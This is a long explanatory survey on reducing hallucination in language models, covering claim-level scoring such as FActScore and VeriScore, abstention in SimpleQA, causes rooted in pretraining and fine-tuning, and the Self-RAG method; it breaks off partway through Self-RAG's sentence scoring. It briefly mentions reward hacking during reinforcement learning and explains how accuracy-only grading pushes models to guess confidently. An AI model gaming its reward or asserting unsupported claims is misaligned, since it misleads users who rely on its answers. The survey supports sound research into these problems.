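# Training Language Models to Make Fewer Unsupported Claims

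## What is an unsupported claim, and how is it counted?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. They write fluent biographies, summaries and answers to medical questions, but some of the statements they make are unsupported. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Training can reduce it, but by how much depends on what counts as an error, and researchers count errors in different ways.

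Suppose a user asks a model about a little-known engineer and gets this reply (the engineer is invented too):

> Elin Varga was born in Győr in 1931. She played the cello in an amateur quartet. She designed the Lenz footbridge, which opened in 1974.

Suppose also that the user has an encyclopedia entry on Varga to check it against. The entry gives the same birthplace and year. It doesn't mention music, although Varga did play the cello in a quartet. It correctly names a colleague as the designer of the footbridge. So the birth details are true and supported, the claim about the cello is true but unsupported, and the claim that Varga designed the footbridge is false. Someone who checks only whether the entry supports each claim will mark both the cello and footbridge claims as unsupported.

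A claim can also be checked against a third source, the text the model learned from. That text may have included a local newspaper article about the quartet, which would support the cello claim even though the user's source doesn't. If it included nothing of the kind, the model may have produced a plausible hobby that happened to be right. The false claim about the bridge might also match the training data, if an old article credited Varga by mistake.

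Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word to mean plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative: text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for the alternative. It calls a claim an extrinsic hallucination if the claim is inconsistent with the training data and an intrinsic one if it is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and it treats truth as a separate matter. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and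 is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination although it is true. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts facts in a summary as hallucinated if the source text does not imply them, "even if they are factually correct".

Claims are hard to check against a model's training data because most developers do not publish it. When Ravichander and colleagues traced invented software packages from eight models back to their origins, only one of the eight had public training data. For the others, they searched collections that the models had plausibly learned from. Most work on training therefore checks claims against Wikipedia, web pages or a supplied passage. In such work, an unsupported claim is a statement that the chosen evidence does not back, whether or not it is true.

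### Scoring a long answer

A long answer mixes supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Judging it sentence by sentence is still too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Its method, which most later work has copied in outline, starts by having a language model split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each. A search program then fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a second model judges whether the passages support it. The answer's factual precision is the share of claims that pass, and its claim error rate is the share that fail.

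Varga's biography splits into six claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the cello, the amateur quartet, the design of the footbridge and its opening in 1974. If the entry supports only the birthplace, the birth year and the opening date, factual precision is three out of six, or 50%, even though five of the six claims are true.

Min and colleagues accepted that gap deliberately. They measured support relative to a source that readers trust, because sources disagree and no complete list of truths exists. Their score also assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong bridge in Varga's biography lowers the score as much as a wrong quartet. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. When human annotators checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT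 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but their errors are still useful to examine. Of 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven were found to be unsupported by reading the whole page, often because it lacked something it should have included, such as a film role that appeared on neither the actress's page nor the film's. Five were matters of opinion, and three were the annotators' own mistakes.

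Opinions and figures of speech are a bigger problem outside biography. A popular explanation of a plant pigment may compare it to a superhero's cape, and FActScore would check that comparison like any other claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It uses each claim as a Google query, and a model compares the claim with the titles and snippets of up to ten results. This lets researchers score answers on almost any factual subject. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and judging the claims.

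With this wider reach, the search results often fail to settle whether a claim is true. Human annotators checked 320 of these claims against the search results and found 55% supported, only nine (2.8%) contradicted, and the rest unsettled. Song and colleagues also examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had marked as unsupported, and found no direct evidence against the unsupported ones. One of these was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and that era together. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims into one "unsupported" class, so a claim error rate of 45% on this measure does not mean that 45% of the claims are false. Most of them may count as errors only because the search engine did not return evidence that settled them.

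### Why precision alone favours short answers

A model that writes one safe sentence about Varga and stops gets 100% precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that producing one correct fact is far easier than producing fifty without an error, yet both earn perfect precision. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were markedly less accurate than those near the start, so stopping early also helps by avoiding the later claims. Accuracy probably drops because training text repeats the opening facts (nationality, profession) most and because early errors lead to later ones.

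Precision therefore needs to be paired with a second measure. The simplest is the detail level, the number of supported claims in the answer. It differs from length because a long answer can be mostly invented. Min and colleagues estimated that Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models from 2023, had very similar precision at the same size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims and Alpaca's about 17. Precision scores alone don't show this difference. Min and colleagues advised also reporting the number of claims and the share of prompts that a model declines, because FActScore leaves declined prompts out of the average.

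Song and colleagues build the companion into the score. They fix a number K, the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, and define recall as the supported claims divided by K, with a ceiling of 100%. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Three invented answers to the same question, with K set at 25, come out like this:

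| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 5 | 5 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Long | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | 100% | 0.77 |

The brief answer ranks first on precision and last on F1@K. F1@K also ranks the long answer, with fifteen unsupported claims, above the medium one, with five. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and that it is debatable whether these are better for readers. K also depends on the task and the other models tested (it was 32 for one set of prompts in their study and 11 for another), which is one reason scores from different papers are hard to compare.

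### Scoring a short answer

Questions with one short answer are easier to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Each response is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A wrong answer is graded incorrect even if the model hedges. Suppose a model is asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. If it gives the right name, Wout Weghorst, but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it is not totally sure, the response is graded incorrect.

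Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the wrong-answer rate is the share it answers incorrectly. Abstentions do not count as wrong answers. For example, suppose two invented models are each asked 1,000 questions and get 400 right. The first declines to answer 500 of the others and gets 100 wrong, while the second always answers and gets 600 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 40%, so they tie on a leaderboard that lists accuracy, but their wrong-answer rates are 10% and 60%.

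Real models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined the rest. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models can recall about particular people, places and things, 38.80% of answers from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B agreed with the reference descriptions, but 30.00% of Llama's answers were hallucinated, compared with 58.67% of Gemma's.

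A model can have a low wrong-answer rate because it declines most questions, so judging its quality also requires the share it answers correctly. In Wei and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on only 19.6% of questions, against 60.8% for GPT-4o, but it declined three quarters of them and got 5.1% right, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right.

Some short-answer benchmarks report a "hallucination rate" that is a different quantity again. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, which measures how often a model guesses when it cannot get the answer right. The two invented models would score 17% and 100%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied at 39% accuracy in that study but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, which means they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions. In the current version of the test,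 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best accuracy is 79%, from Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, from a version of Gemini 4. That 4% is a share of the questions the model did not get right, so its wrong answers are a smaller share of all questions.

The long-answer and short-answer rates also sometimes share a name. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, report "hallucination rates" of 61.9% and 60.6% for Qwen3-8B. The first is a claim error rate, the share of statements in its long answers that failed the check. The second is a wrong-answer rate, the share of short questions it got wrong. The two figures are close by coincidence. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that improves on short questions also improves on long answers.

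### The stages of training, and retrieval

Both kinds of score serve to test models, and researchers also use them to train models, at several different stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict each next word. As OpenAI points out, the statements in that text aren't labeled true or false. What the model can later recall without looking anything up is called parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

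In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on prompts paired with good answers so that it produces similar ones. People can write these answers, or the model can generate them. For example, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each prompt, scored them with VeriScore, and kept the one with the highest precision as the training example.

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. The model learns to make the better kind of answer more likely and the worse kind less likely. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Human labeling is slow for this task. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite a figure of about nine minutes for a professional to check one biography. They use software to choose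 the better answer instead, either by running FActScore or by measuring how consistently a model gives the same answer when asked about each claim repeatedly. The second option needs no reference text, but it assumes that the model is more confident about claims that are true.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually use a fixed collection of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains. A scoring program gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those with higher rewards. This lets the model learn from its current mistakes, but it can also learn to write answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

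In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. RAG can be added to a finished model or combined with any of the training above. The natural test of a claim is then whether a given passage supports it, but this brings back the Varga problem, since the passage may not address the claim, may be mistaken, or may be about somebody else. Retrieval also does not guarantee that the model will stick to the retrieved passages. PerplexityAI had a search engine when Min and colleagues tested it, and could have achieved a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page, but more than a quarter of its claims were still counted as unsupported.

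## Why does ordinary training lead models to state things they cannot support?

Researchers have traced unsupported claims to three parts of ordinary training. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Fine-tuning data often includes facts the model did not learn in pretraining, which can teach it to answer even when it does not know. And most tests of finished models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores may produce models that guess.

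### Pretraining rewards likely text

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real continuation. Training tries to make this loss small, and the loss is calculated the same way whether or not the text is true.

Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?", to which the correct answer is Paris. A model that almost always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it gets a very high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many places, including wrong ones such as Antarctica, will probably get a much lower loss.

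As an invented example, suppose the training text contains ten correct wordings of the answer, all equally common. The first model gives each wording a probability of one in a million, for an average loss of 13.8. The second gives each 5%, for a loss of 3.0, and spreads the other half of its probability over wrong places. Pretraining favors the second model, even though it is wrong half the time. But a model that gave each correct wording 10% would have a loss of only 2.3 and make no errors, so the loss doesn't reward falsehood itself. Tian and colleagues note that errors appear when a model fits its training text poorly or is asked a question whose answer isn't in that text.

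Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the date wasn't in its training data, a model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text.

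Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it is used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as invalid otherwise. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model is bad at classifying birthdays that were not in its training data, so it will also write false ones.

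How many it writes depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. Statisticians use this share to estimate how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the sample never gave. A model could memorize every single mention and still have to guess about those people. With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem guarantees that

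error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. This is a fair approximation only when N is very large. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million, but no minimum above zero with 10,000.

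The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. Relaxing these assumptions should make errors more common, according to Kalai and colleagues. Relaxing the calibration assumption can instead reduce errors, because a badly calibrated model can avoid them, for instance by always abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces calibration on its own, because if the model's probabilities for its favored answers were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the loss. GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions fit this argument, since its confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, but further training can produce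 models to which it does not apply.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, also blame pretraining, but they think the main problem is that popular facts crowd out rare ones. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. They have some evidence that models retain traces of the rare facts. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B's answer was right 13% of the time, but the right answer was among its fifty likeliest for 32% of questions. (With fifty guesses, some of those hits are luck.)

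Their method pairs wrong answers that the model favors with the true answer, then trains on the pairs with DPO and the usual next-word loss. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. Training on the same facts without DPO reached 30.0%, so about two thirds of the gain came from showing the model the answers. With Llama3-8B, however, training without DPO lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%.

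PretrainRL doesn't test Kalai and colleagues' bound. Despite its name, it continues the training of existing base models, and Liu and colleagues neither measured singleton rates nor varied how often a fact appears in pretraining. They also trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions and reported accuracy on PopQA. The main text describes no separate test questions, so the gains may largely come from memorized answers.

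### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

If the answers used for fine-tuning come from people or other models, they can contain facts that the model being trained never learned. Several researchers suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to assert things without basis. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S.

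To find out what the model already knew, the researchers first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting 17 answers per set. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as Unknown, and otherwise as one of three grades of Known. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They used accuracy on new questions as a proxy for hallucination, since the model could answer these only from what it already knew.

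The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. The Unknown facts did almost no harm when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy, after five to ten passes through the data, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Its accuracy on the questions it had originally known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

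A linear formula fitted the results well across all the mixtures. Learning a set of only Known facts raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and learning a set of only Unknown facts lowered it by 8.3. Learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy, by less than half as much, on kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

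A later test confirms the drop in accuracy but casts doubt on the habit. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, accuracy on well-known facts again fell, by about 15 points, as the models learned unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the unknown facts were left out.

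Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of answering about things the model has never seen, both kinds should have done equal damage, because both train that habit. They conclude that new facts mostly overwrite old ones with similar names, so a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece may start putting Milan there too. Adding self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the output of an earlier copy of itself, cut the 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

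Much of what Gekhman and colleagues measured therefore looks like damaged memory. But the experiment with invented places used only one kind of fact and doesn't explain why the harm spread to unrelated questions. It also concerns questions the model could once answer, and provides little evidence about those it never could.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how unfamiliar training examples affect a model's answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on the same trivia questions and varied only the answers. The first copy was trained on the correct answer to every question. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, meaning those the untuned model usually got wrong. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions. As test questions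 became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

They argue that a model can't easily learn to connect an unfamiliar question to its particular answer during fine-tuning, so it lowers its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. In a multiple-choice version, where the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were all B or C, the model drifted towards an even split between B and C on unfamiliar test questions. This result is better evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to assert what it doesn't know than the drop in PaLM's accuracy is.

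Relabeling also helped PaLM. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model for 50 passes on a set of facts, half of them Unknown, and it answered every question and got 61.2% wrong. When they replaced the Unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know", the model answered 55.6% of questions and got 61.8% of those right. That means wrong answers fell to about 21% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from 38.8% to about 34%.

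The problem can also affect reward models, which stand in for a checker during reinforcement learning by predicting how it would score an answer. In the long-answer experiments, Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's answers. Many of the correct claims in those answers were unfamiliar to Llama 2, and the reward model learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. A second reward model, trained on Llama 2's own answers, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave biographies a factual precision of 47%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second, with about as many true facts. For plots of books and films, the corresponding figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

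### Grading that rewards guessing

Suppose a model is 20% sure of its best answer to each of 100 questions, and the grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If the model answers every question, it can expect 20 points and 80 wrong answers. If it always abstains, it gets no points and no wrong answers. Guessing would still earn a higher expected score if the model were only 1% sure of each answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's confidence.

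They also found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a passable answer that contains errors. The title of the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states this half of the argument.

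In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The survey of benchmarks shows an incentive for developers but doesn't measure how strongly they respond to it. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments come closer to directly testing how scoring affects a model's guessing. In one, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A model that is 20% sure should then guess, because it loses an average of 2 points by answering and 3 by abstaining. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so the same model should abstain. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed more and more under the first reward and abstained more and more under the second.

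### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models, although some writers think it is always inevitable and the statistical bound can seem to support them. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it can do far less than a typical language model. They also argue that search does not solve the problem, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

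Another difficulty is what the theory counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 argument builds on, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. This makes the bound apply under either definition, but it leaves out false claims that the model copied from its training text. The theory also counts a long answer as one error whether it contains one false claim or twenty, so it doesn't predict what fraction of claims will be false.

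Liu and colleagues object that teaching a model to say "I don't know" conceals its errors without resolving them, and can make it abstain too often. This objection is reasonable for facts that the model has partly learned. But if the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model has nothing to recover, and it should abstain unless it can look the date up.

### Which methods address which cause

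Retrieval methods, including Self-RAG, address gaps left by pretraining by supplying the missing facts when the model answers. Factuality tuning instead raises the probability of the more accurate of the model's own answers. Because it trains on the model's own answers, it also avoids much of the problem caused by fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. FLAME, a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, targets that problem directly. Relabeling unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" also addresses it.

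Reinforcement learning can change the incentive to guess if it rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly, as TruthRL does, but not if it rewards only correct answers. Of these methods, only retrieval can supply a fact that the model never saw in training.

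## How does Self-RAG train a model to retrieve and to criticise its own text?

Self-RAG trains a language model to look things up while it writes and to grade its sentences against what it finds. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, built it on Llama 2, a family of open models that is now long out of date, and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It is the usual starting point for work on models that retrieve and then check themselves.

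Asai and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of ordinary RAG. First, it fetches a fixed number of passages for every prompt, even a request for a poem, and off-topic passages can make an answer worse. Second, it doesn't check whether the answer follows from the passages.

Self-RAG adds a few "reflection tokens" to the model's vocabulary. Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, usually words or parts of words. A reflection token is an extra unit with a fixed meaning, such as "the passage fully supports this sentence". The model writes reflection tokens among its ordinary words, and the program running the model uses them to decide when to search and which of several draft sentences to keep.

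### The four groups of tokens

Self-RAG writes an answer in segments, and in the experiments each segment is one sentence. The reflection tokens come in four groups:

| Group | What it marks | What the judgment depends on | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether to fetch passages | The prompt and any text so far | Yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the prompt | The prompt and the passage | Relevant, irrelevant |
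| Support | Whether a passage backs the sentence | The prompt, the passage and the sentence | Fully supported, partially supported, no support |
| Usefulness | Whether the response is helpful | The prompt and the response | 5 (best) to 1 |

"Continue" means the model keeps using a passage it already has. "No support" also covers sentences that the passage contradicts. Retrieval, relevance and support tokens apply to individual sentences, while each answer in the training data ends with one usefulness token.

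In practice, the tokens' meaning depends on the instructions that Asai and colleagues gave GPT-4, the OpenAI model that supplied the original labels. For retrieval, they asked whether finding documents would help produce a better response. In their worked examples, the answer is yes for the capital of France, even though it is widely known, and no for a short story or the area of a circle with a given radius.

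The retrieval token therefore classifies the kind of request, not whether the model knows the answer, because GPT-4 had no information about which facts Llama 2 could recall. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with systems that search only when the model reports not knowing the answer, which is that models are poor judges of what they know. Self-RAG avoids this problem but does some unnecessary searching.

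The relevance examples are fairly strict. If the question is how old someone must be to run for the US House of Representatives, a passage giving the age for the Senate counts as irrelevant. Usefulness measures whether the response meets the request, and its definition explicitly excludes whether the response is true. In one example, the question asks who the British prime minister is as of 2023, and the response says that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022. The response is true, but it gets a 2 because it doesn't answer the question.

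### From GPT-4's labels to a marked-up training set

Paying people to label every sentence would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label samples from their training data, with separate instructions for each type of label. After throwing out replies in the wrong format, they had 12,594 labels for retrieval, 19,317 for relevance, 11,181 for support and 3,831 for usefulness.

They then checked 20 labels from each group by hand. They agreed with GPT-4 on 19 of the 20 for retrieval and for relevance, 18 for support and 16 for usefulness, where most disagreements were between neighboring grades. With samples this small, agreement on 18 of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

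Asai and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the critic, on the roughly 47,000 labels, because labeling the whole training set with GPT-4 would have been costly and hard for others to reproduce. The critic learned to predict the label from the same inputs, and it matched GPT-4 more closely on retrieval and support than on usefulness.

The critic's job was to mark up 145,619 pairs of prompts and answers. About 63% of these came from general collections of instructions, such as Alpaca and ShareGPT, and the rest from sets that call for factual knowledge, such as Natural Questions. The answers already existed. The markup went like this:

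1. The critic reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether retrieval would help. If not, it adds a usefulness grade and the pair is finished.
2. If retrieval would help, a search program fetches passages, using both the prompt and the whole answer as its query. Other software splits the answer into sentences.
3. The critic decides whether each sentence needs a passage. Sentences that don't need one stay as they are.
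4. For a sentence that does need one, the critic grades several retrieved passages for relevance and support.
5. One passage goes into the text just before the sentence, along with its grades. If several passages are relevant and support the sentence at least partially, the one with the highest search score goes in. If none qualifies, the program picks one of the others at random.
6. The critic adds a usefulness grade at the end.

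In one of the finished examples, the question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. The marked-up answer starts with a retrieval token, a Wikipedia passage that contains the premiere date, and a token marking the passage as relevant. The original answer, "October 23, 2016", comes next, followed by a token for full support and a usefulness grade of 5.

This procedure never rewrites an answer, so a sentence that no passage supports stays in the training data. In an example about delegating tasks, one sentence describes a graphic designer making invitations, but the passage inserted before it is about who should attend a software design workshop. The critic marked the passage as irrelevant, but the model still trains on the sentence. Self-RAG therefore learns to write unsupported sentences as well as to label them, so avoiding them depends heavily on how it later chooses between sentences.

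The search in step 2 can also use the answer to find matching passages, because the answer already exists. When the finished model answers a new question, the search can use only the question and what the model has written so far. The training passages are therefore likely to fit their sentences better than the passages the model retrieves in use.

Adding passages may reduce the harm that Kang and colleagues found from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. If a passage containing such a fact comes just before the sentence that states it, the model can learn to take the fact from the passage instead of learning to guess. Asai and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but the finished model relies heavily on its passages. On two sets of trivia questions, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models they checked. Adding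 passages wouldn't reduce the harm from training answers that have no supporting passage.

### Training the generator

The model that answers users is called the generator. It starts as another copy of Llama 2, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters, and trains on the marked-up answers by ordinary next-word prediction. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reflection tokens, training maximizes the average of

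log p(*y*, *r* | *x*)

which is the log of the probability that the model gives to the answer and its tokens together. The training program treats "fully supported" as one more item to predict, just like the next word of a sentence. By the end, the generator can produce all four kinds of token itself and no longer needs the critic.

The generator receives retrieved passages as input, but the training program masks them from the loss, which means that errors in predicting their words do not count. A passage can be much longer than the sentence after it, so without masking, much of the generator's training would go toward learning to write encyclopedia text, which the search program will supply anyway.

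Self-RAG uses no reinforcement learning. The critic is used only before the generator's training begins, and during that training the generator writes no answers of its own and receives no reward. Asai and colleagues contrast this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on separate reward models during training and needs much more compute.

Some later papers wrongly say that Self-RAG is trained with reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) describes the generator's training as next-word prediction together with "reinforcement learning-based optimization". *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) lists a 2024 paper by Asai and colleagues, apparently Self-RAG, among studies that use reinforcement learning. The mistake is understandable, because reward models inspired the reflection tokens and Self-RAG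 uses those tokens to score sentences. But it uses the scores only to choose between sentences that the trained model has written, not to update the model's weights.

Other methods teach retrieval by reinforcement learning. *RAGOCR* (2026) describes Search-R1 as learning when to search and what to search for without any demonstrations. *R3-RAG* (2025) starts with demonstrations and then rewards the model for reaching the correct answer and for finding relevant documents. Self-RAG's generator instead imitates the critic's decisions about when to retrieve, and its training never tests whether retrieving led to a better answer.

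Self-RAG also learns to grade support using only labelled sentences that a person or another model wrote, but in use it has to grade its own. Its sentences may contain different kinds of errors, particularly if it misreads a passage while writing and misreads it again when grading.

Developers can also get similar behavior from a general model without special training. *RAGSmith* (2025) notes that software for building AI agents usually prompts the model to retrieve when uncertain and to verify its answers against the retrieved text. Tang and colleagues call a system "agentic" if the model decides, as it runs, whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. Self-RAG's generator decides whether to retrieve, but its search queries follow a fixed procedure.

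### Deciding when to search

When Self-RAG answers a prompt, it first computes a probability for each retrieval token. It could simply search whenever "yes" is the likeliest, but by default it compares the probabilities with a threshold, δ, and searches if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage searching. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.15 and "no" a probability of 0.45. The ratio is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25, which is above the threshold, so Self-RAG searches even though "no" is three times as likely. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers with citations, they set the threshold to 0, which makes the model search almost every time. Users can change the threshold without retraining the model.

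If the ratio is below the threshold, the model writes the next sentence from parametric knowledge. The sentence gets no support token because there is no passage to compare it with. It is graded only for usefulness, which doesn't depend on truth, so an invented fact would go unchecked.

If the ratio is above the threshold, a program called Contriever searches Wikipedia for passages. Asai and colleagues used Contriever unchanged, so Self-RAG's training does not improve the search. The model normally receives five passages. For biographies and trivia questions, it receives five more from a web search engine.

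Self-RAG handles the passages in parallel, whereas many RAG systems put them all into one prompt. For each passage, the generator writes a relevance token, a candidate for the next sentence, and then a support token, so five passages produce five candidates.

### Choosing a sentence

The program gives each candidate a score and prefers the highest. With the default weights, the score is

score = P + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

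P is the probability that the generator gives to the sentence itself, given the prompt, the passage and the text so far. The other terms come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens, so a confident "fully supported" counts for more than a hesitant one. In the main text, Asai and colleagues describe each of these terms as the probability of the best token in its group. Their appendix gives more detailed rules:

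- Relevance is the probability of "relevant" divided by the total for "relevant" and "irrelevant". It runs from 0 to 1.
- Support is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported", after scaling the three support probabilities to add up to 1. It also runs from 0 to 1.
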